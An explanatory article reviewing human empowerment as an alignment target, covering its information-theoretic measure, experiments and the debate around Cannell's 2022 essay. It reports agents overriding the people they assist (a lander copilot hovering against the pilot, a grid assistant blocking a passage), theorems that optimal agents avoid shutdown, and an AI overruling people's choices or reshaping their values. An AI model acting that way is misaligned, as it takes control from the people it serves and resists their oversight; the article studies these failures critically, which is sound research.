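# Critiques and Defenses of Human Empowerment as an Alignment Target for Advanced AI

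## Measuring control, and the first machines built to increase it for people (2005–2021)

Human empowerment is a proposed alignment target for advanced AI. A system built to this target would increase people's power to bring about whatever they may want, without first learning what they want. The proposal is based on a measure of control that three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire published in 2005, and on the observation that money, health, knowledge and freedom of movement are useful for almost any purpose. Critics reply that people often want things that don't increase their power, and that a machine that maximizes measured control may overrule the people it should serve.

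The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. Developers commonly train such systems on a reward, a number that stands for success. They either write the reward by hand or have the system infer it from human behaviour. Inference is hard because people act against their own aims, change their minds and sometimes do not know their aims, and a slightly wrong reward can lead to serious harm, as Myers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. An empowerment target avoids this inference. The assistant still needs a model of what a person can do and what would follow, but not of which outcomes the person prefers.

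### Control as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, turned the preference for having options into a quantity. They wanted a score that any organism or robot could try to raise, whatever its body and surroundings, and they summed up the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrated the same preference with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. They used the example to introduce preparedness, the idea that it is better to have options, other things being equal.

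Their method treats the world as a communication channel. An agent sends a message by acting and receives it through its sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that could get through:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here *A* is the action or sequence of actions, *S′* is the later state as the agent senses it, and *p(a)* gives the proportions in which the agent chooses among its actions. *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action tells about the later state:

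$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the later state before one learns the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose a person has four buttons, each leading to a different state. If they press each button equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the later state, and knowing which button was pressed removes all of it, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons lead to the same state, pressing all four equally often yields only 1.5 bits, because the shared outcome occurs half the time. Pressing each duplicate button a sixth of the time and each of the others a third of the time makes the three outcomes equally likely and gives the maximum, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the buttons don't affect the outcome, empowerment is 0 bits, however many there are. Unreliable buttons also reduce empowerment.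 Two buttons that each work nine times in ten, and otherwise produce the other's outcome, give about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for two perfect ones.

Klyubin and colleagues computed the measure for an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay put. Every move succeeds, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells within reach: log₂ 5 for one step, log₂ 13 for two, and log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, for five. A fixed box lowers the five-step figure to as little as 5.86 bits because it puts some cells out of reach. A box that the agent can push raises the figure to as much as 7.79 bits because the agent then controls the box's position as well as its own. The gain disappears if the agent has no sensor for the box. Whoever specifies the sensors therefore decides which kinds of control count, and the gain is the same whether or not anyone has a use for the box.

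### Capacity, actual behaviour and reachable states

Researchers have since worked with three related quantities, and a result for one need not hold for another. Channel capacity is the original, and it assumes that the person could use the available actions in the best possible proportions. Effective empowerment, a term from Myers and colleagues, is the mutual information under the way a person actually behaves, without taking the maximum. The simplest substitute counts the states that a person could reach. For the four buttons, in bits:

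| What the buttons do, and how the person uses them | Log₂ of reachable states | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four distinct outcomes, all buttons used equally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four distinct outcomes, always the same button | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two buttons share an outcome, all used equally | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| One of four outcomes at random, whatever the button | 2 | 0 | 0 |

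The influence that a person actually exerts can never exceed the capacity, because the capacity is the maximum over every possible way of behaving, including the actual one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use this step in a longer chain of inequalities in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They also note that in a world without chance, capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events, so counting them is enough to calculate it. The last row of the table shows how this equivalence no longer holds when chance is involved.

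The choice among the three is partly practical. Computing capacity means searching over all ways of behaving, which is rarely feasible in large or continuous worlds. An assistant can estimate effective empowerment from behaviour it observes. Myers and colleagues also prefer this measure because it favours the states people head for over others they could reach. However, if a person always does the same thing, the measure doesn't count their freedom to do otherwise.

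Two further settings matter in the experiments below. The planning horizon is how far ahead an agent looks when it scores an action. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies value for each step of delay. At a factor of 0.7, one bit of empowerment three steps away counts as about a third of a bit now, and at 0.1 it counts as a thousandth.

### Salge and Polani's replacement for the Three Laws

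The 2005 measure described an agent's control over its own future. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that a robot should also increase the empowerment of a person nearby. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people, then to obey them, then to preserve itself. Salge and Polani objected that robots cannot reliably understand words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute, so they looked for quantities that would produce similar behaviour without relying on language.

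"Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics" matches each of Asimov's laws to a channel between actions and sensors. To protect a person, the robot maximizes human empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to their own sensors. Obedience corresponds to transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It is high when the robot stays within the person's influence and responds predictably. Self-preservation corresponds to the robot's own empowerment, which drops to zero if the robot breaks down.

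In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but only if the person is close enough to walk through. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes within a fixed distance. The robot has no empowerment within that distance, so if it maximized only its own empowerment, it would keep away from anyone able to switch it off. Transfer empowerment is higher in a ring at the shutdown distance, where the person's next step decides whether the robot keeps running. Salge and Polani concluded more generally that control over a shared part of the world is limited, so one party can't have full control without leaving the other with none.

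That made it hard to combine the three quantities. A strict ranking like Asimov's would put human empowerment first, but some action nearly always raises human empowerment slightly, so the robot would almost never get to the other two. The alternative is a weighted sum, which a computer-controlled companion used in a dungeon game that Christian Guckelsberger and Salge had built. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then removed the enemies. The player may well be better off with a living companion, but the formula doesn't determine the right weights.

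Salge and Polani conjectured that the weights might become unnecessary if the robot looked far enough ahead. Human empowerment alone could then lead it to preserve itself and respond to people, because a broken or unresponsive robot leaves people with fewer options later. They did not demonstrate this, as their simulations looked only a few steps ahead. Salge and Polani considered the method best suited to avoiding immediate obstruction. They gave environmental laws as an example of what it would miss, since these restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later. They also said the three quantities are not a complete account of ethical behaviour.

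### A copilot for a lunar lander

The first test with human users that its authors knew of came three years later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", added one term to an assistant's ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot E_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers everything else the assistant should do, such as avoiding collisions, and the weight *c*<sub>emp</sub> sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

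Du and colleagues first tested their empowerment assistant with a simulated person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. They compared it with an assistant that tried to infer the person's goal. With the person boxed in at the centre and only two candidate goals, one of them correct, the goal-inference assistant succeeded every time, in 2.57 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. It sometimes dropped a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clue. The empowerment assistant succeeded in all 100 trials without having to guess the goal, but took 4.8 steps on average. Du and colleagues therefore recommend goal inference when the possible goals are few and known.

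The human test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. A copilot program could alter the player's commands. It earned reward for landing at the right place but could not observe where that was, and had to infer it from only the player's last 20 inputs. True channel capacity was too slow to compute during play, so the researchers used a rougher measure, the variance of the end points of ten random flights simulated from each position. Because the player and copilot steered the same craft, this measured how controllable the craft was for the two together rather than for the player alone.

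In *AvE*, twenty people each flew a lander for 50 rounds with an empowerment copilot and 50 with a copilot trained on the landing reward alone, in counterbalanced order and without being told how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds on average with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). They also rated their control over the lander higher with the empowerment copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked. The only rating that remained significantly higher for the empowerment copilot was for whether its actions made parts of the task easier.

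These results depended on a small weight. In trials with simulated pilots, Du and colleagues tried values of *c*<sub>emp</sub> from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best performance at 0.001, which they then used with people. Larger weights pushed the copilot towards stabilizing the craft, and when the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which could prevent landing. Critics and defenders of empowerment have since disagreed over whether the hovering shows a flaw in the target or only in the crude substitute for it. The successful copilot also had a reward for landing, so the study tested empowerment as a supplement to a task and not as a complete objective.

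### Doors, dead ends and the planning horizon

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, removed the task reward in their grid experiments. They started from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources, survival and influence. Writers on AI risk usually cite this thesis as a warning about what machines will seek for themselves. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead reasoned that if most goals call for options, giving someone options should help with most goals. They relied on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that most reward functions favour an action that opens a larger set of future states, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Because the theorem covers most possible goals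 rather than all of them, it does not guarantee that more options will help any particular agent.

They measured "choice" instead of channel capacity, which would have required access to a simulator and to the other agent's list of actions. Discrete choice counts the states that the other agent may reach within the horizon, given how it behaves. Entropic choice is the uncertainty about which of those states it will be in. In a deterministic world, this equals the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. Both measures gave the same outcomes on the grids. The agent receiving help, the "leader", was a program trained to reach an apple. The assistant got no reward for the apple and no information about the leader's goal.

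In the door scenario, the leader could reach the apple only while the assistant stood on a distant switch. The tests used horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. The assistant held the door open with longer horizons and the higher discount factor, but did nothing useful with short horizons and the lower one, because the extra room beyond the door was too far away to affect the score.

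In the dead-end scenario, the door was open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage, so the leader needed no help. An assistant with a long horizon and the higher discount factor stayed out of the way. With a short horizon and the same discount factor, it blocked the entrance to the passage. The passage offered few moves, so each cell inside it scored badly over one or a few steps, and the high discount factor weighted those future low scores heavily enough that the assistant acted to prevent them. By maximizing the leader's choice as defined, the assistant kept the leader from reaching the apple, which was all the leader had learned to do.

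Franzmeyer and colleagues say suitable settings can avoid this failure, and Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, cites the same results as an early test of AI that empowers others. However, the failure is easier to avoid on a small grid like theirs, where looking 12 steps ahead amounted to looking infinitely far ahead. The researchers also ran the method from *AvE* on the same two problems at every horizon from 1 to 12, and it did worse. It opened the door only at horizons 2 to 5 and left the passage clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 passed both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspected that the cause was the method's substitute measure, which mixes the two agents' empowerment.

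For larger environments, they looked only one step ahead and measured "immediate choice", the unpredictability of the leader's next move. In a foraging game that required two agents to cooperate, an assistant trained on this score performed nearly as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three protectors trained on the score prevented the leader's capture more often than protectors trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because the score gave feedback at every step while the reward came only after a capture. The score tracks danger well in tag because a cornered leader has few sensible moves. But a leader that was indifferent among its moves because none of them helped would score just as high as one with many good moves.

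## Cannell's 2022 essay and whether more power serves what people want

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their assistants on small grids and in simple games. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell proposed a similar target for AI that equals or exceeds human ability. The AI would maximize other agents' empowerment and, he argued, would not need a detailed model of their values, because nearly all long-term goals require power.

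### From selfish to altruistic AI

Cannell's argument starts from the claim that at least one of these four statements must be true:

1. Agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment in realistic environments.
2. An approximate drive for empowerment is of no use to a highly capable AI.
3. A highly capable AI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximizes.

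Cannell thought convergence was intuitively obvious and well supported. He added that if it were false, that would be good news for alignment in another way, presumably because machines would then have less reason to seek power. If convergence holds, even a rough drive for empowerment should help an AI plan. An AI that plans in a world full of people also needs some model of them and of itself, so he accepted the fourth statement.

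Cannell pictured the selfish and altruistic systems as having nearly the same parts. Each learns a model of the world, predicts what would happen under different plans, and identifies particular agents in each predicted future. A module then estimates how much power those agents would have, and the system chooses the plan with the highest estimate. The selfish system gives the module its own predicted state, while the altruistic system gives it the predicted states of people. Cannell inferred that nearly every technical objection to the altruistic system applies equally to the selfish one, and that anyone who thinks the altruistic system impossible should therefore also doubt the danger from the selfish one.

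One reader replied under the essay that all four statements could be false and that Cannell had not shown otherwise. The objection seems right, because even if power is useful for most goals and an AI can model people well, an AI that cared about people would still need to know what they wanted the power for. The comparison between the two systems also seems incomplete. A selfish AI that misjudges its own power may fail to get any, but an altruistic AI that misjudges people's power can still affect them greatly.

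### Convergence over a long horizon

In the comments on his essay, Cannell wrote the convergence claim as a formula. Let *V*(*w*<sub>t</sub>) be the value that a person places on the state of the world at time *t*, and *P*(*w*<sub>t</sub>) the person's power in that state. The planner *f* returns the best course of action for whichever sum it receives, and γ is the discount factor:

$$f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(w_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t V(w_t)\right) \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1$$

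When the far future counts almost as much as the present, planning for a person's power should lead to nearly the same actions as planning for what the person values. Cannell claimed this for a wide class of values, based on instrumental convergence.

Cannell used the same reasoning to answer an objection from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure of what we want tends to become unreliable once we optimize it hard. He replied that the best plans for increasing empowerment converge with the best plans for almost any reasonable goal, so a longer horizon should make empowerment a better proxy. He thought that relying on a model of people's values would be worse, because those values change and errors in the model compound over time. An AI that accounted for this uncertainty properly would have to consider a very wide range of possible values, and he argued that planning for that whole range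 is equivalent to maximizing empowerment. An AI that instead locked in today's values might preserve a mistake.

Cannell conceded with the "almost" in his title that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, beyond some reasonable cutoff. An AI would have to learn the short-term part from people, which he expected to be much easier than learning their long-term values.

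The formula requires that maximizing power be close to the best plan for each goal, which is a stronger claim than that power is useful for most goals. Suppose a person has savings that grow by 5% a year and wants to spend them on one celebration within the next 50 years, the larger the better. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting a year multiplies the value of the celebration by 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, so they should hold it now. At 0.99, the multiplier is about 1.04, so they should save until the fiftieth year and then spend everything. An assistant that maximized their savings would follow the same plan for 49 years and then oppose the celebration, where all the value lies.

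### What the theorems prove

Cannell referred to "convergence theorems" in support of his formula. The best-known results of this kind come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the source of the theorem that Franzmeyer and colleagues relied on. They defined the power of a state *s* as the average, over many possible reward functions *R*, of how well an agent could do from there:

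$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

*V*\*<sub>R</sub> is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control, and rescales the rest to the size of a single step's reward. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two dead ends has a power of 2/3, the expected reward of the better one. Power measures success at goals, whereas empowerment measures information, so a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other. Turner and colleagues described situations in which they thought only their own measure matched intuition.

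Their proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the futures available on the right include a copy of every future available on the left. For any reward function that makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that makes right strictly better. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as going left. Turner and colleagues also proved that agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time tend to end up in the larger of two sets of permanent outcomes. Shutdown leaves such an agent with a single permanent outcome, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

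"Most" here counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although people are much more likely to have some goals than others. The results also concern perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds. Even there, the option with more power can be the worse choice for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals and the second for two thirds. This can happen because power is an average, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many. An assistant that always chose the higher average would choose wrongly for most people in such a situation.

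Myers and colleagues tied empowerment itself to reward in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. As far as they knew, theirs was the first formal link between maximizing one and maximizing the other:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

Here ℰ is the person's effective empowerment, summed over time with discounting, and *J* is the reward they obtain, averaged over the goals they might have and scaled from 0 to 1. The constant *e* is about 2.72. The theorem assumes that the person's chance of choosing an action rises exponentially with β times its value, so a higher β means they pick better actions more consistently. It also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state, that their possible goals are spread evenly over all the ways of assigning rewards to states, and that the discount factor is close enough to 1.

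The inequality sets a minimum for the average reward. If β equals *e*, an empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. A second assistant with an empowerment of 0.04 guarantees only 0.2, but the inequality allows the person to obtain 0.9 with its help. Maximizing empowerment raises the minimum but may not produce the highest reward, and the guarantee covers an average over goals instead of any one person's goal. Myers and colleagues also use the assumption about reaching every state to conclude that the effects of present actions fade in the long run, a conclusion that does not suit choices people cannot undo.

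Their experiments are more encouraging. They paired assistants with a simulated cook, trained to imitate human play, in the cooking game Overcooked. The average reward in a cramped kitchen was 91.3 with the empowerment assistant, 39.2 with an assistant that inferred the cook's reward, and 69.3 with one that acted at random. The empowerment assistant also did best in the other two kitchens. However, effective empowerment gave the assistant some indirect information about the cook's aims. The game also gives the cook little reason to give up options permanently, which is the situation in which critics expect problems.

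### Recent challenges from philosophy

Philosophers have studied instrumental convergence mainly to judge whether AI will seek power, but their results also bear on whether people should want their own power maximized. Gallow asked in *Instrumental Divergence* what rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found that they would be biased towards preserving their own desires, leaving less to chance, and having more choices later. The last two tend to raise empowerment, which gives Cannell some support. But these biases are only tendencies across many possible desires, and Gallow did not conclude that agents converge on seeking power.

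Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defended a limited version of the thesis. He described each option by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about with it. If one option's set contains all of another's and more distributions, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set, though not certain to, because its favourite distribution may lie in both. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent will almost surely choose it and will even accept some risk to get it.

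But most real choices involve trade-offs. Moving to a city for work opens some possibilities and closes others that staying near family would keep open, and neither set contains the other. Tarsney proved that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. Empowerment measured in bits gives every option a number, so his result implies that in some cases an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option with fewer bits. Tarsney expects convergence to predict more when agents have a good chance of near-absolute power. That condition would fit Cannell's distant future, in which AI has vastly increased human abilities, better than it would fit an assistant helping someone choose a job.

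*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power. The second claim is harder to establish because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. Likewise, a person may agree that a higher salary would help with most of their plans and still turn it down to look after a parent. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

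### Power that people may not spend

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, objected in November 2022 that people value power as a means to what they ultimately want, such as friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that maximizes human power would help people gain it, but would have reason to oppose them when they traded it for those things. Byrnes thought the AI would also prefer people who had no wish to make that trade.

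Suppose a person can reach eight outcomes, which gives them 3 bits of empowerment in a world without chance. They buy something that leaves four outcomes within reach, or 2 bits. The purchase reduces their empowerment by 1 bit whether they treasure it for life or regret it the next day. If they instead spend the money on a course that will open sixteen outcomes next year, a far-sighted assistant may approve, because having 4 bits later can make up for the loss now. The assistant values spending only as an investment in future options. Myers and colleagues acknowledged the problem with a similar example, in which a family that has a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but no one wants an assistant to keep families from having children.

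Cannell agreed that a pure empowerment maximizer would always favour long-term power over short-term enjoyment. But he argued that much spending that seems to give up power converts it into another kind. Money spent on an evening with friends, for example, buys social influence. He accepted that an expensive meal eaten at home alone is an exception. On his account, an empowerment maximizer would still value friendship for the influence it brings, which is the substitution of means for ends that Byrnes was worried about.

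Cannell also suggested matching the AI's discount rate to the person's, so that it would accept the person using up some of their power. But the convergence formula holds only as the discount factor approaches 1, and he acknowledged that plans for power and plans for value diverge when the factor is too far from this limit. Discounting the future so that people can enjoy their power therefore weakens the argument for maximizing it.

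Cannell also described success in two stages. The AI first builds up people's power, and people then use it as they like. Byrnes agreed that this would be a very good outcome but doubted that the proposed goal would produce it. During the first stage, an AI with the goal of keeping people powerful would foresee that they would use up their power and would prevent it, for instance by removing their desire to do so. Cannell replied that designers could have the AI maximize people's empowerment as of a fixed date. If the date were 2048, its goal would not depend on how people used their power in 2049. Byrnes accepted that an AI with this stable goal would not have the particular problem he had raised.

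The fixed date also causes problems. Until 2048, any purchase that leaves a person with fewer options on that date still lowers the score, and people who die earlier never get to use what the AI saved for them. Cannell suggested replacing the single date with a continuous schedule, plus a discount rate and a model of short-term wants that the AI would learn from people. Byrnes thought adding other aims was a step in the right direction. But he suspected that good enough additions would make the empowerment term unnecessary or even harmful, since an AI with the goal of helping people flourish would empower them anyway as a means to that end.

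### Whether the AI would reshape people's values

An AI could also raise people's power by changing what they want. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the essay, compared a person's changing values to water running downhill. Some streams end in a nearby pond, but many rivers reach the same ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source. He argued that a maximizer of human power would aim to make people want power for its own sake. Someone who began with ordinary human values, a sadist and an agent that wanted only paperclips would all end up with the same values.

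Cannell thought the image was backwards. He replied that the future branches and that the path to power differs with each person's starting point and circumstances. He also saw little reason for an AI to alter people, since a more capable AI could produce wealth for them more effectively than it could train them to produce it. Byrnes had asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone from one that spends Monday brainwashing them to be hungrier for power. Cannell's answer gives a practical reason to expect the AI to gather the resources, but nothing in the formula itself counts against brainwashing.

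The incentive depends partly on how empowerment is measured. Suppose someone always presses the same one of four buttons. If an assistant persuaded them to use all four equally, their effective empowerment would rise from 0 to 2 bits, even though they had gained no new options. Channel capacity doesn't depend on a person's habits, but habits still affect which states people reach. Thrifty people usually reach states with more options, so an assistant that maximized capacity over many years could still have an incentive to make people thriftier.

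Byrnes gave the example of friendship. Smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, might one day coordinate people better than trust does. An AI might then install the contracts and remove people's feelings of trust and friendship, leaving them with more power. Byrnes would consider that a loss however much power people gained. He saw it as an instance of Goodhart's law, because friendship and fun usually accompany empowerment, but a strong optimizer would find the cases in which they don't. Steiner made a similar point about the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that an AI seeking surprising compressibility would create beautiful music. Music is compressible, but an AI seeking only compressibility would produce something else.

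Cannell's main reply was that the AI must preserve a person's identity, because it has to find the same person in the predicted future to calculate their empowerment there. Someone it had changed beyond recognition would no longer count. He added that the AI could use a conservative model of the humanity it was empowering, and could learn directly that people value friendship and fun. Steiner answered that identity would then act only as a constraint, and that the AI would still search for the most powerful being that passed its test for being the same person, changing everything the test left out.

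Cannell partly agreed. Without a way to preserve identity, he wrote, the AI would want people to make constant sacrifices for the long term, and it might have an incentive to change their discount rate to match its own. In the essay itself, he acknowledged that optimizing only for empowerment could eventually remove some human values, though "clearly not all or even the majority." He expected competition among future minds to have a similar effect anyway.

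He also expected an altruistic AI to preserve people's identity much as a selfish AI would preserve its own. It is less clear whether this would protect their values. Gallow found that rational agents tend to preserve their desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, an AI could preserve itself while its goals changed, and could likewise preserve people while their values changed. It would have to include a person's friendships in its test of identity to protect them, and its designers would then need the kind of knowledge about human values that Cannell hoped to do without.

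## Objections about overruled choices, inflated scores and the AI's own power (2022–2024)

Readers commenting on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* objected that even an AI that left people's values alone might overrule their decisions. They also questioned whether a high empowerment score would mean useful control. Cannell discussed the worry that the AI would first seek power for itself.

### Choosing to have fewer options

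The commenter JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if, after 500 years of a full life, she decided that she no longer wanted to live. Cannell answered that an AI maximizing only her empowerment would never want her to give up, but he suggested two ways she might still get her wish. The AI might already have made her so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered, or it might be serving all of humanity and accept her death because humanity's total empowerment would hardly fall. The AI would not give her decision any weight in either case, and the second implies that it would be least willing to let the most powerful people die.

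JenniferRM replied that if she had to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might validly want, "we're back to corrigibility", which she considered an admission of failure. Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct, pause or shut it down. She added that the AI would also resist much smaller losses of power, since anything below the maximum would score worse. Cannell said there would be nothing to negotiate, because the AI would already want to give her more options. That reply covers people who want more power but misses her example of someone who wants less. She had earlier proposed that the AI should offer its help and act only with permission. This rule would protect her decision, but the empowerment target doesn't imply it, so designers would have to add it.

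Stephen Zhao, who had decided against a research project on human empowerment partly because of this problem, gave less final examples. A tourist takes a submarine deep into the ocean, where they can do little. An environmentalist volunteers to be tied to a tree in protest. Each wants to commit to a decision and accept its consequences. Cannell saw the submarine trip as another conversion of money, this time into knowledge and a good story to share. One could say something similar of the protester if the protest is likely to succeed. But the protest depends on the protester being unable to leave, so an assistant that kept untying the rope would restore their options and defeat their purpose.

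Zhao considered adding a second mode, in which the AI would infer a person's goal and help with it, and a separate module to detect when the person meant to commit. He thought this would create its own problems. It would also require the AI to infer what people want, which an empowerment target was supposed to avoid.

Cannell's main reply was that an ideally aligned AI would also prevent people from ending their lives. In his view, such an AI would follow coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He imagined a contented man, Bob, who develops a benign brain tumour that makes him want to die. Before he fell ill, Bob would have wanted the AI to intervene in such a case, and he would probably accept a cure afterwards. Cannell added that most people don't want to die and prefer that others don't either, and that agents give more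 weight to the distant future as they become better at predicting it. He therefore counted the AI's refusal as evidence in favour of an empowerment target.

Bob's case is persuasive because it appeals to what Bob himself values. JenniferRM described a considered decision with no illness behind it. An AI guided by people's values could treat the two cases differently, whereas empowerment falls to zero in both. Zhao pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia, which he considered the moral choice in certain situations. He also worried about someone who wants to die, can't, and feels worse and worse. Cannell expected that curing the suffering would remove the wish to die, but he acknowledged in another discussion that an AI maximizing people's empowerment might give too little weight to their pain. He also accepted that his convergence formula does not hold for people who want to die,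 so his defence rested on a claim about what people would want on reflection.

### The hovering copilot and the stair fence

Zhao and Cannell also disagreed about the lunar lander copilot, which tended to hover when its empowerment term had too much weight. Zhao took this as evidence that human empowerment is "not a safe target for optimization." Cannell blamed a badly set parameter of the kind found in nearly all machine learning systems, since the copilot did help at other settings. He also thought the game was too short to test his argument. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live for years after landing, he argued, a far-sighted copilot would land it, because running out of fuel would end all the pilot's options.

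Cannell is probably right that a longer planning horizon would prevent the hovering in a world like that. But the copilot would then land because of what landing made possible later, while the pilot might simply want to land. The weight that worked doesn't support his case much, because Du and colleagues found it by testing which setting gave the best landings, which required knowing what the pilots wanted. And if results from the game don't carry over to reality, as Cannell argued, the copilot's success is no better evidence than its failure.

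Zhao doubted that choosing the time horizon would be simple. A short horizon makes the AI short-sighted, a long one leads to the hoarding that Byrnes described, and any fixed cutoff causes odd behaviour just before and after it. He thought the cutoff might have to change with circumstances, which would be hard to build.

In another online discussion, a critic told Cannell that people often sensibly restrict themselves, with fences on stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that keep live wires out of reach. Cannell replied that these restrictions raise power in the long run because death, disability and addiction destroy options. A person can therefore gain power by giving up access to an addictive drug in advance. The critic answered that a perfectly rational person would not need the fence, so the AI could account for the fence's value only if it had a model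 of human irrationality. The critic thought that building this model involved most of the difficulty of alignment.

Suppose a person at the top of the stairs can reach sixteen outcomes if they don't fall, and that a fall would leave them badly injured with no further choices. With a fence, their channel capacity is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Without it, the fall is a seventeenth possible outcome, which raises their channel capacity to log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, so an assistant that considered only channel capacity would remove the fence. If the assistant instead considered how much power the person is likely to have afterwards, and expected an accidental fall one time in ten, it would keep the fence, because the average is 3.6 bits without it (0.9 × 4) and 4 bits with it.

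Cannell thought it was generally a mistake to model human irrationality. He argued that if a child doesn't understand what the fence is for, the AI should calculate the child's empowerment using its own better model of the world, which predicts the fall. But to predict how often the child will fall, the AI has to predict the child's errors as well as know how dangerous the stairs are. That may be easier than the critic feared, since the AI can learn from past accidents, but those accidents don't show which risks people accept. The AI would calculate the same figures for a climber with a one-in-ten chance of a crippling fall as for the child, so it would keep the climber off the mountain too.

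### Scores without useful control

The original measure counts the information that an agent's actions carry to its own sensors. Cannell noted in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an agent can raise this score by connecting its actions to its senses more directly. In a world of text, it could use an echo command, which prints back whatever the agent types. Twenty letters would carry about 94 bits (20 × log₂ 26) without changing anything beyond the screen. In a three-dimensional world, a mirror has a similar effect, because each movement produces a different image. An assistant that maximized this measure for a person could therefore score well by placing them in front of a mirror.

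To solve this, Cannell proposed measuring how actions affect the state of the world, as predicted by the AI's model. The position of a person's body is already part of that state, so seeing it in a mirror adds nothing to the measure. This largely removes the problem of sensory feedback, but the measure still counts every distinguishable difference equally. Someone who fills a notebook with random digits changes the state of the world by many more bits than someone who decides which of two cities to live in.

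Channel capacity also counts actions that a person could physically perform but would never find. In Cannell's example, anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain fairly short strings of characters, and a simple calculation of capacity counts that money as already theirs. Similarly, the owner of a safe with a six-digit code has the same capacity whether or not they know the code, because the calculation assumes that they can choose the right digits, so an assistant maximizing capacity would have no reason to tell them the code.

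Cannell suggested counting only the states that an agent can probably reach, given realistic limits on its computing power. He expected any highly capable AI, selfish or altruistic, to solve this problem for itself. But a selfish AI needs to model only its own limits, while an altruistic AI needs to know what each person can work out. That knowledge is close to the model of human error that he had hoped to avoid in the fence case.

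One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* described a failure that remains even when the measure uses states. In this scenario, the AI forces a person to stand in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person is then "maximally 'in control'", but is unlikely to bring about anything they want.

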